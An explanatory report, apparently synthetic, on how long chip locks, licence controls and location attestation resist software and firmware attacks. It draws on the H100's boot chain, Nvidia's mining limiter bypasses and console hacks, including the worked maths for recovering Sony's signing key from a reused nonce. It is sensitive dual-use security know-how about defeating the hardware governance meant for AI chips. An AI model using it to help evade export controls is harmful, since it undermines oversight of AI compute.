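# How long locks and tracking on chips withstand software and firmware attacks

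## How a chip enforces a rule, and what counts as breaking it

An access control on a chip limits what the chip does, or whether it runs at all, even if whoever holds it wants otherwise. Phones and game consoles have had such controls for years. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers and legislators have proposed similar controls for those chips, and ways to check where a chip is after it leaves the seller.

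Rules on a chip are hard to enforce after sale because the buyer keeps it for years in a building the seller may never enter. The law already sets some conditions that continue to apply after sale. Under a US rule of November 2026, chips already running in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the operator starts renting large amounts of their computing power to companies based in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). But conditions that exist only on paper are easy to evade. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An amendment text of June 2026 would require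 exported chips to carry a mechanism for detecting such diversion (House Rules Committee, 2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put a measure called the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, but the bill had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

A seller who wants the chip itself to enforce the condition can choose among three controls. One is a performance limit, which restricts one of the chip's abilities but leaves it running. For AI chips, CNAS describes a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. This would let a buyer run many small jobs but not combine the chips into a machine large enough to train a leading model.

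A licence lock stops or slows a chip that has no valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the commercial example of Intel On Demand, where customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. Offline licensing, the version proposed for AI chips, would allow a fixed amount of computation per licence. It would need a trustworthy meter on the chip, and the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for such mechanisms, with no functional prototypes.

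To check a chip's location, a server sends it a message, times the signed reply, and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. The resulting location report restricts nothing unless someone else acts on it.

The owner can beat a performance limit or a licence lock only by making the chip do something its maker built it not to do. A false answer that the verifier accepts is enough to beat a location report, and the chip can keep working normally.

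### One start-up, from power-on to signed report

All three controls depend on the chip running only its maker's firmware. NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. Only part of how a current AI chip checks its firmware is public. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the sequence of checks on the Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip, by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software and comparing it with Nvidia's patents and papers. Some of what follows is their inference.

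The checks use public-key signatures. Nvidia holds a secret number, the private key, and puts a matching public key where the chip can read it. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a file, but anyone with the public key can check it. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail.

When an H100 powers on, a small controller on the chip starts from its boot ROM, the first code the chip runs. The maker sets this code permanently at manufacture. The boot ROM reads the next piece of firmware, checks Nvidia's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller makes the same check from outside the chip. Engineers call this secure boot. The root of trust is the small part of the chip, including its keys, that every other check depends on.

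The sequence then runs through the owner's computer. The driver, the program that lets an operating system use the chip, includes firmware for the chip's main control processor. It places two firmware images in ordinary memory, where the owner can read and change them, and sends the chip their location and signatures. The controller copies the first image and checks it. Once running, the first image copies the second into the chip's memory and checks it. The owner can supply any file, but the chip will not run it without a valid Nvidia signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

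The H100 can then enter a protected mode that makes it a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. Gu and colleagues tested this mode by reading, as a curious owner might, every position in the 16-megabyte window through which the host computer accesses the chip's control settings. With the mode off, about 8 per cent of positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, most of the rest returned error codes, and only 1,042 still returned a value. Nvidia has not publicly documented what each of those positions does.

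The final step is attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its identity and the firmware it runs. NVIDIA explains in a post on confidential computing with the H100 that it burns a different private identity key into each chip's fuses, which are links in the silicon that can be set only once. The chip combines its fused secret with fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component or setting.

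A verifier then follows a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements tying a key to its holder, from the chip up to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the top certificate in case the driver has supplied a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked (is no longer trusted). Last, it compares the fingerprints with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware.

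Nvidia designed this for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the machine's operator. In export control, the customer and the operator may be the same company, and that company is the one suspected of breaking the rules. O'Gara and colleagues note that most work on chip security protects users, whereas here the users could be the attackers. This matters on the H100, where the host computer switches the protected mode on or off. Gu and colleagues also note that the design does not protect against an operator who stops the service. A seller who relies on attestation must therefore decide in advance how to treat a missing report, because an owner who faces no penalty for sending none has no need to forge one.

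### Where an attacker can aim

The driver is the most exposed part, because it runs on the owner's machine and Nvidia has published some of its source code. An owner who changes the driver can get around any limit that exists only there. Even in protected mode, the link between driver and chip is not fully secure. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands were encrypted, but that someone in control of the host could alter some of the bookkeeping data around them to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

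Signed firmware can contain programming errors. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the H100's protections ensure the chip "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware", which concerns who wrote the code and whether anyone has altered it since. An owner who finds an error can send the firmware an input that makes it skip a rule, without changing any signed code.

After the error is fixed, the owner can try to reload the flawed version, which still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip keeps a one-way counter of the lowest firmware version it will accept, for instance by burning a fuse at each security update, and the start-up code rejects anything older. The counter must also survive a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might time a loss of power so that the chip fails to save the new value. NVIDIA lists firmware revocation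 among the features it added over the two chip generations before the H100, and counts rollback among the attacks the H100 should resist. But the counter advances only after the chip has accepted the newer firmware, so an owner who never installs the update can keep running the flawed version.

A flaw in the boot ROM is worse for the maker because every later step in the boot sequence depends on the ROM. An attacker who takes control at this point can load altered firmware and, depending on the design, may also be able to make it look genuine in the attestation report.

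Attackers can also try to steal keys. The maker's signing key would let a thief produce firmware that every chip of that model accepts. The identity key inside a single chip is less valuable but still useful. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who could read this key could copy it to a second device and leave that device in a permitted country to answer location checks while the real chip worked elsewhere.

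An attacker who has the chip in hand can also use fault injection, which disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it skips or miscomputes a check. Others open the package and read or alter the circuits inside. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats the H100 covers, but describes the chip's memory only as secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Gu and colleagues place opening the package outside the threats the design addresses, and add that the attempt would probably ruin the chip. Both accounts are consistent with a chip that resists casual tampering but is not guaranteed to withstand a specialist laboratory. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) likewise finds that makers of commercial chips do not typically design their security to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Firmware locks are the quickest to deploy,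 as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges, but a physical attacker may need to defeat only a single point on the chip.

The network between chip and verifier is the last target, and it matters mainly for location reports. An owner may try to make a chip appear closer to a server than it is by speeding up its replies over a private line, or may attack the servers that time the replies.

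### Repair, and how far one break spreads

An attack's ingenuity matters less than whether the maker can repair chips it has already sold and whether the attacker has to start again on each chip. A reusable break is a bypass that, once found, works on every chip with almost no extra effort. A per-chip attack needs separate work on each chip.

| Point of attack | Can the maker repair chips already sold? | Usual reach |
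|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, with a new driver, if the chip rejects the old one | Reusable |
| Bug in signed firmware | Yes, with new firmware and rollback protection | Reusable |
| Old firmware | Yes, but only on chips that have taken the update | Reusable |
| Boot ROM | No; the fix goes into newly made chips | Reusable if software alone can trigger the flaw |
| Maker's signing key | Only if the chip already holds a replacement public key | Reusable |
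| One chip's identity key | No, but the verifier can revoke it once someone reports the theft | Per chip |
| Physical chip | Rarely; new firmware can add some checks against faults | Per chip, unless it exposes a shared secret |
| Network | Yes, at the verifier's end | Depends on the site and its connections |

A "yes" in the middle column assumes that the owner installs the repair. Phone owners generally want security updates, but the owner of a restricted chip may prefer to keep the flaw. NIST also observes that many devices rarely or never receive new firmware. CNAS proposes a security module that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was current. Revocation can also fail because, as NVIDIA notes, verifiers working offline may rely on an outdated list.

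An attack that can be reused across chips costs less per chip than one that must be repeated on each. If finding an attack costs F and applying it to each of N chips costs c, the total is F + cN. With invented figures of $1 million for F and $2,000 for c, attacking the 2,400 chips of the Malaysian case one by one would cost $5.8 million, or about $2,400 a chip. A reusable attack would reduce c almost to zero and the total to about $1 million, or about $420 a chip. Even the higher figure might not deter a buyer of hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The need to attack each chip separately protects the seller only when the work is slow, requires rare skills or destroys a large share of the chips.

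The two kinds of attack also overlap. A laboratory may spend months extracting a copy of the firmware from one chip, and other people may then find a bug in it that works on every chip that runs it. Some controls also fail before an attacker has compromised every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a buyer divides a training job between two clusters that are supposed to stay separate, a few compromised chips could pass the combined results between the clusters.

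### Four dates for one broken lock

How long a lock lasted depends on which event is counted as its end. The first partial bypass is the earliest demonstration that defeats the lock for some tasks, models or versions. A full bypass restores everything the lock withheld, on at least one chip, for whoever found the method. A public tool lets an owner without special skill do the same. The repair date is when the maker releases a fix.

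Take an invented chip that goes on sale with a lock holding it to half speed:

- Month 5: a programmer notices that one driver version lifts the limit for a single type of job.
- Month 14: a university laboratory uses fault injection to restore full speed on the chip on its bench, and copies out the firmware.
- Month 22: a group that has studied the copy publishes a program that exploits a bug in it. Any owner can download it.
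- Month 24: the maker releases corrected firmware, which also raises the rollback counter.

The lock's time to break can correctly be given as 5 months (first partial bypass), 14 months (full bypass) or 22 months (public tool), and its time to repair is 24 months. An enthusiast's website might report 5 months, while the maker would probably prefer 22. The repair figure also makes the maker look slightly better than it should, because the two months between the tool and the fix measure exposure only for owners who update at once. If an owner refuses the fix, the chip remains exposed for the rest of its life.

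O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of around three years. The hypothetical lock held back ordinary owners for 22 of those 36 months and a capable laboratory for 14, so which figure a defender needs depends on the attacker they expect.

Public records can also mislead about when a lock was first broken. They show when someone announced a bypass, but smugglers and intelligence services have strong reasons to keep one secret, so the first break may have come earlier. For a lock with no known bypass, records can show only how many months it has gone without one becoming known, and that number means little without some idea of who tried to break the lock.

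## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that ran at about half speed when its owner used it to mine Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. This limit is the closest precedent for the locks that governments now want on AI chips, because Nvidia makes those chips too, the limit restricted only one use of the hardware, and owners could earn money every day by removing it. The dates are also well known, because companies that wrote mining software publicly announced their progress against the limit to attract users.

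To mine cryptocurrency, a computer puts one number after another through a fixed calculation, called a hash, and the network pays whoever first finds a result that meets its target. A graphics card's earnings depend on how many millions of hashes it can compute per second (megahashes per second, or MH/s). When Ethereum's price soared in early 2021, miners bought graphics cards faster than Nvidia could make them.

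Nvidia's stated aim was to get cards to gamers (Wuebbling, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, 2021). It launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time. Smith (*NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, 2021) also saw a commercial benefit, since fewer used mining cards would reach the second-hand market when the boom ended. Used mining cards had flooded that market in 2018.

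### How the limiter recognised mining

The limiter had to distinguish mining from a graphics card's other work. According to Wuebbling, the driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and then cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. Nvidia did not say which attributes. Smith pointed out that Ethereum mining is easy to spot because it consists almost entirely of reads from random places in memory, at the full speed the memory allows. He had not seen the limiter slow any other work on the first card that had it. A licence lock, by contrast, does not need to identify the workload.

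The driver also treated a narrow data connection and the lack of a monitor as signs of mining, because miners often run many cards from one computer with each card set up this way.

Before the launch, Nvidia told reporters that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". In a later statement, printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, it claimed only that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver, because a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

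The handshake protected the limiter, but the driver seems to have been what slowed mining. When Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022, a new driver was enough to restore full speed on cards already in use. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which changing the driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 to 103 MH/s when mining Ethereum Classic, a currency nearly identical to Ethereum. The firmware and the chip ensured that the card ran only with a driver Nvidia had signed and, on later cards, only with a recent one.

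### A signed driver without the limit

The first card with the limiter, the RTX 3060, went on sale on 25 February 2021. On 15 March, 18 days later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) repeated reports that a new Nvidia driver removed the limit. Nvidia had sent the driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows test programme, and had left in code meant for internal use. Notebookcheck gave the card's mining speed as 25 MH/s with the limit and 45 to 50 MH/s with the new driver.

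Nvidia had mistakenly released a driver without the mining limit, so no attack was needed. The signature checks correctly accepted the driver because it was genuine. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had no expiry date, copies were already circulating, and miners who installed it had no reason to replace it. He put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, which would pay back the $329 list price in 66 days.

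The driver did limited damage because it ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because the check on the width of the data connection still worked. It was a partial bypass in the terms of the previous section, though anyone with a suitable computer could use it from the first day.

Nvidia's fix took two months and applied only to new cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May needed driver 466.27 or later. (Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel.) In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) made what he called an educated guess that Nvidia had probably blown one or more fuses in the new chips so that they rejected older firmware. The newer firmware would reject older drivers, and the newer driver would apply the limit. This would be rollback protection, but set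 at the factory, where the owner could not decline it.

In late May Nvidia added the same limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. These models had sold without a limiter since the previous autumn, and Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would keep their full speed. The $1,500 RTX 3090, the most expensive card in the range, never had the limit because its return on the purchase price was less attractive to miners.

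### Seventy per cent without touching the lock

The revised limiter, version 2, held for about three months. On 15 August 2021, a new release of the mining program NBMiner raised restricted cards from 50 per cent of their full mining speed to between 68 and 70 per cent (TechPowerUp, *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*, 2021).

The program left the limiter in place and was designed to avoid triggering it. *NBMiner v39.0*, the release notes from its developer, NebuTech, describes a target that the user could set as a share of the card's unrestricted speed. A higher target produced more hashes but raised the risk that the limiter would detect the mining and slow the card severely. NebuTech recommended 68 per cent as a stable value for most machines.

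In a test by the Hong Kong site HKEPC, reported by UNIKO's Hardware, an RTX 3080 Ti reached 55.07 MH/s under the limit and 72.23 MH/s with the target at 69 per cent, a gain of 31 per cent. Raising the target to 70 per cent was enough to trigger the limiter. Any control that has to recognise a workload probably leaves a margin like this, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every miner would also slow some customers who were not mining.

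One Nvidia driver, version 471.11, defeated the method on Windows. Miners could simply use a different version.

Other miners worked around the limiter without disabling it. It slowed only the mining of Ethereum and a few similar currencies, so a program named T-Rex mined Ethereum at the speed the limiter allowed and used the card's remaining capacity to mine a second currency. In March 2022, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*, custom-built cards appeared on a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Their makers had avoided the limiter altogether by using Nvidia's laptop chips.

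### The full unlock and the stolen files

On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a Slovenian company that runs a market in computing power for miners, released software that completely removed the limit on version 2 cards (date from 絵踏 2022, on a Japanese hardware news site). The software worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm. Several outlets confirmed by measurement that it worked, which mattered because an earlier "unlocker" had turned out to be malware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* gives 77 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti before the unlock and 108 to 110 MH/s after. The starting speed was already about 70 per cent of the unlocked speed, so the testers were probably using software tuned to avoid detection by the limiter. The unlocked speed was roughly double the 55 MH/s of HKEPC's untuned card.

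PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions a few RTX 3060 owners who saw no improvement from the unlock. Two models that Nvidia had launched in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, carried a third version of the limiter and stayed restricted for another 12 days. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported a release that brought them to about 90 per cent of full mining speed.

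| Limiter | Cards | On sale from | First partial bypass | Full bypass, as a public tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | First RTX 3060s | 25 February 2021 | 18 days (Nvidia's own driver) | 14 months |
| Version 2 | Revised RTX 3060; LHR versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | Mid-May 2021 onwards | About 3 months (70 per cent of full speed) | 11 to 12 months |
| Version 3 | RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12GB | 2022 | Under 5 months (90 per cent of full speed) | None documented |

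The figure of 11 to 12 months should be treated with caution because someone stole Nvidia's files during that time. Nvidia discovered an intrusion into its network on 23 February 2022 and confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed the theft and said it had taken about a terabyte. In a message that Sophos reproduced, the group first demanded that Nvidia issue a firmware update removing the mining limit from the whole RTX 30 series, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if it did not. The group later demanded that Nvidia also make its drivers open source, but Nvidia kept the limiter.

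Within a week of the discovery, the group had put part of the material online. ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* quotes the group's claim that the files included the limiter's source code and that a capable developcould build a bypass from them. The group also said it had a finished bypass for sale, which TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) describes as a full bypass of version 2. If that was true, someone had fully broken version 2 by 28 February, about nine months after it went on sale. But the group seems never to have published the bypass, and no independent test of it is on record.

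No documented evidence connects NiceHash's release to the theft ten weeks earlier, though the timing is suspicious. NiceHash did not explain its method, and Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, took this as an attempt to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw. Mining programmers had already made progress without stolen code, since the 70 per cent method predates the theft by six months. A second company, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock shortly after NiceHash, which could reflect either a shared source or ordinary competition. The year that version 2 lasted may therefore reflect only how hard the limiter was to defeat, or also how well Nvidia guarded its own network.

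### What a year's delay was worth

Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, when the network began selecting validators instead of rewarding guesses. A version 2 card bought in late May 2021 could therefore mine Ethereum for a little under 16 months. If its owner installed each new tool on the day it came out, the card would have run at half speed for under three months, about 70 per cent for nearly nine, and full speed for the last four. Over the whole period, the limiter would have reduced the card's total output by roughly a quarter, or less if the owner used the spare capacity to mine a second currency.

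The full unlock also came late in the boom. In March 2021 an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day at under 50 MH/s. In May 2022 an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, though it was more than twice as fast, so each MH/s earned around a third of what it had a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimated that the card would need nearly a year to pay for itself. At a constant $3.50 a day, a card bought on the day of the unlock would have earned about $460 by mid-September, little more than a third of its price.

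The delay therefore covered most of the period in which the restriction mattered. This was partly luck, because Ethereum's developers chose the date of the switch, which had already slipped past June. Export controls have no comparable date after which the restricted work stops being worth doing.

None of the accounts from the time measures whether more cards reached gamers. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, months before the full unlock, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*. But supply was improving over the same period, and Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* put Ethereum at half its peak price by May. Either change could have lowered card prices without the limiter.

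### The firmware tools of 2023

Earlier attacks on the limiter had used drivers and mining software. In August 2023 two hobbyists, known on forums as Veii and Kefinator, independently released tools for attacking the firmware. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) described the tools as the end of a barrier that Nvidia had maintained for about a decade. Since the GeForce 900 series, a security processor in each chip had prevented the card from starting with unauthorised firmware.

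The headline overstated what the tools could do. A firmware file normally goes through two sets of checks before a card runs it. Nvidia's installation program, which runs on the owner's computer, checks that the file suits that model of card, and the security processor then checks the file's signature. Both tools were copies of the installation program with its checks removed, so the security processor could still reject the file.

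Accounts differ on which cards would accept modified firmware. TechPowerUp wrote that owners could load their own modified firmware on cards up to the RTX 20 series. Veii, on TechPowerUp's forum, claimed full access only up to the generation before that and "half access" on the RTX 20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* noted that Kefinator doubted his own tool could load modified firmware on any card. The accounts agree that the RTX 30 series, which had carried the mining limiter, and the later RTX 40 series would run only unmodified firmware with a valid Nvidia signature.

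Owners could still take firmware that Nvidia had signed for one card and load it onto another, for instance to raise an RTX 4090 from 1.07 to 1.1 volts or to give it a higher power limit. A valid signature does not by itself tie firmware to one model, which matters to any maker that sells restricted and unrestricted versions of the same chip. This method cannot change a limit set in the silicon. When a forum member asked whether RTX 3090 firmware would enable the processing cores that Nvidia had disabled in the RTX 3080 Ti, others replied that it would not, because fuses on the chip set the number of cores.

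## Game consoles from the PlayStation 3 to the Xbox One

Nvidia's mining limiter slowed one kind of work on a card that would otherwise run any program. Game consoles have a much tighter lock, because they run only software that the maker has signed. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains that makers care so much about this lock because they sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so widespread copying could put them out of business.

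Console histories also give some of the best dates for when attackers broke a lock. A maker sells millions of nearly identical machines to owners who can take them apart at leisure, and hobbyists who get past the lock usually announce it publicly.

| Console | On sale from | Public bypass | Point of attack | Could the maker repair consoles already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Early 2010, partial | Memory connections | Partly; Sony removed the feature the attack started from |
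| | | Later in 2010, copied games | USB software | Yes, but owners could reinstall older firmware |
| | | December 2010, signing keys | Sony's signatures | No |
| Xbox 360 | Late 2005 | After about 12 months, owners' own software | Software flaw | Yes |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018, full | Boot ROM | No |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024, partial | Software for running apps | Yes, within weeks |
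| | | By March 2026, full, original model only | Boot ROM, by fault injection | No |

### PlayStation 3: four years or twelve months

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 on 11 November 2006, according to a reader's comment on Slashdot (2010). Unusually, Sony let owners install Linux, a free operating system, through a feature called OtherOS. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to memory and hardware, blocked Linux from using the console's 3D graphics. Linux users found a way around this restriction, which Sony then blocked with an update. Otherwise, nobody broke the console's security for more than three years, according to slides from the University of Arizona.

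Sony then brought out a slimmer model without OtherOS and said the change would save money. A few months later, in early 2010, a hacker known as Geohot ran Linux on an older console and took control of the hypervisor through fault injection on the memory connections. The attack was unreliable and needed awkward hardware, and few people knew what to do with the copies of the hypervisor it produced. Sony still responded by removing OtherOS from the older consoles too.

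Later that year someone released PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners play copied games. It exploited a flaw in the operating system and did not need to break the hypervisor or the console's security processor, because the hypervisor let programs run without checking that they had a valid signature. Sony fixed the flaw, but a leaked service tool let owners go back to the older firmware. The PlayStation 3 had no fuses to record which firmware version it had reached.

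On 29 December 2010, the group fail0verflow presented a much deeper break at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), include a table of how long 12 locked devices had lasted. Michael Steil, a guest speaker who had studied console hacking for years, presented the table.

| Device | Year | Time to break | What the hackers wanted |
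|---|---|---|---|
| dbox2 (television receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Own software |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, own software |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Own software |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Own software |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, own software |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed it | Own software, piracy |
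| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Own software, use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Own software |

Steil argued that hobbyists who want to run their own programs do most of the hacking of a console, and that pirates benefit afterwards. In the court transcript of the talk, Justia's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, he told makers that "either you support Linux on your hardware or it will be hacked". He argued that the PlayStation 3 had lasted because it already ran Linux, so the time it took to hack should be counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux. That gives 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360.

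Steil had this explanation before the PlayStation 3 was broken. Three years before presenting this table, he had shown an earlier version that listed the console as "not yet", and his post from that period, *Playstation 3 Hacking*, already recorded what had motivated each break. The timing of Geohot's attack also fits the explanation, because it came within months of the slim model's release, after three years with no such attack.

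The figure of 12 months is less certain. Steil did not say which two events he had measured between. Geohot's partial bypass came a few months after the slim model, and the talk came more than a year after it, so Steil probably meant PSJailbreak. But nobody at the talk knew who had made PSJailbreak, and its obvious use was piracy, a demand OtherOS had never met. One reader commenting at Hackaday (2010) objected that the people who broke the Xbox 360 and the Wii specialized in finding software flaws and rarely used Linux. OtherOS also gave Geohot his way in, so an open feature can help attackers as well as satisfy them.

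The table also supports the simpler explanation that more elaborate security takes longer to break. Steil noted that devices with such security tended to last longer, but he warned that correlation is not causation. The times also depend on which end date is chosen. The earlier table gave the iPhone one month and the later one gave it 11 days, though the phone's 2007 lock could not have changed between the two tables.

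### How a repeated number revealed Sony's private key

The group's most serious finding concerned Sony's signatures. Sony encrypted its firmware, so fail0verflow first had to decrypt it. With control of the operating system, they could use the security processor to decrypt Sony's programs. They then found a missing length check in the code that read Sony's list of revoked software, and used it to extract more encryption keys. With the decrypted files, they could examine the signatures.

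Sony used a standard signature scheme based on elliptic curves, in which the signer works with these numbers:

- e, a fingerprint of the file, which anyone with the file can calculate
- k, the private key, which is the same for every signature
- m, a secret number that the signer should choose at random for each signature
- G, a fixed public point on the curve

The signature is a pair of numbers, R and S:

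R = the x-coordinate of the point mG

S = (e + kR) / m

The real calculation keeps only remainders after division by a large public number, but the equations can be rearranged in the usual way. Nobody has a practical method for working back from R to m. The second equation contains two unknowns, m and k, so one signature does not reveal either. A second signature adds another equation, but also another unknown if the signer chooses a new m.

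Sony used the same m every time. Two signatures, on files with different fingerprints e₁ and e₂, then share the same R:

S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m

Everything here except m is public, so an attacker can calculate m and put it back into the first equation to find k:

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

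Suppose, using small invented numbers, that the private key k is 7, the repeated number m is 2 and R is 4. Files with fingerprints 10 and 6 get the signatures S₁ = (10 + 28) / 2 = 19 and S₂ = (6 + 28) / 2 = 17. An outsider who knows only the fingerprints, R and the two signatures can calculate m = (10 − 6) / (19 − 17) = 2, and then k = (2 × 19 − 10) / 4 = 7. The mistake is also easy to notice, because R depends only on m, and two signatures with the same R must have used the same m.

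With k, fail0verflow could sign software that a PlayStation 3 accepted as Sony's own. They still lacked some keys and could not, for instance, sign games, and they had not reached the code that loads the hypervisor. But by 3 January 2011 Geohot had published what SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) described as the console's root key, which could sign any code.

Sony could do little for consoles already sold. According to bushing and colleagues, Sony could not update or revoke two of the earliest programs in the start-up sequence. It could replace several later ones, but the console could not effectively refuse the old versions. The console checked their versions only after running them, using a second reading of its memory, and an attacker could make that reading differ from the first. One error in how Sony used the signature scheme had given attackers a break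 they could reuse, although the scheme's mathematics had held up.

### Xbox 360: a strong hypervisor and a weak disc drive

Microsoft's Xbox 360 went on sale about a year before the PlayStation 3. Its hypervisor verified every program before allowing it to run, and the console encrypted its memory and checked it for changes. Some updates blew a fuse inside the processor to prevent a return to older versions of the system software.

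Hackers ran their own software on the Xbox 360 after about 12 months. By the end of 2010, the hacking group fail0verflow knew of two major software attacks, the King Kong hack and the JTAG hack, and Microsoft had fixed both. Pirates also changed the disc drive's firmware, which let them play copied games without running any unauthorised program on the main processor. Fail0verflow had no interest in piracy and did not count this as breaking the console, though it probably cost Microsoft more than the software attacks did.

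Attackers later defeated the Xbox 360 with a fault-injection method, the Reset Glitch Hack, but the hypervisor's software held out much longer. In icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, the programmer behind the later Bad Update attack rates the hypervisor among the most secure code Microsoft has written. He says it had only one earlier software flaw, probably introduced by a compiler. He had searched the code for years without finding anything significant, but succeeded when he tried again after seven years as a professional security engineer.

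A lock can weaken with age even if nobody changes it, because attackers become more skilled and share what they learn. In October 2026 a developer named Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, which gets past the Xbox 360's hypervisor by exploiting delays in the console's mechanical hard drive. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, describes it as persistent and as a "softmod", a modification made in software alone. The Xbox 360's lock lasted either one year or nearly 21, depending on which event counts as breaking it.

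### Nintendo Switch: an error in Nvidia's boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 mobile processor. The console went on sale in March 2017, according to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018). Thirteen months later, on 23 April 2018, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the security researcher Kate Temkin had released code that could take control of the console as it started.

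The flaw was in a recovery mode that accepts data over a USB cable. The boot ROM did not properly limit how much data it copied, so an attacker with physical access to the console could overwrite memory that the processor was using to run its start-up code. This gave the attacker control of the chip before any later protection took effect. Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the attack compromised the entire root of trust and exposed secrets stored in the chip's fuses. The flaw did not depend on the device maker's software, so other products with the same chips had it too.

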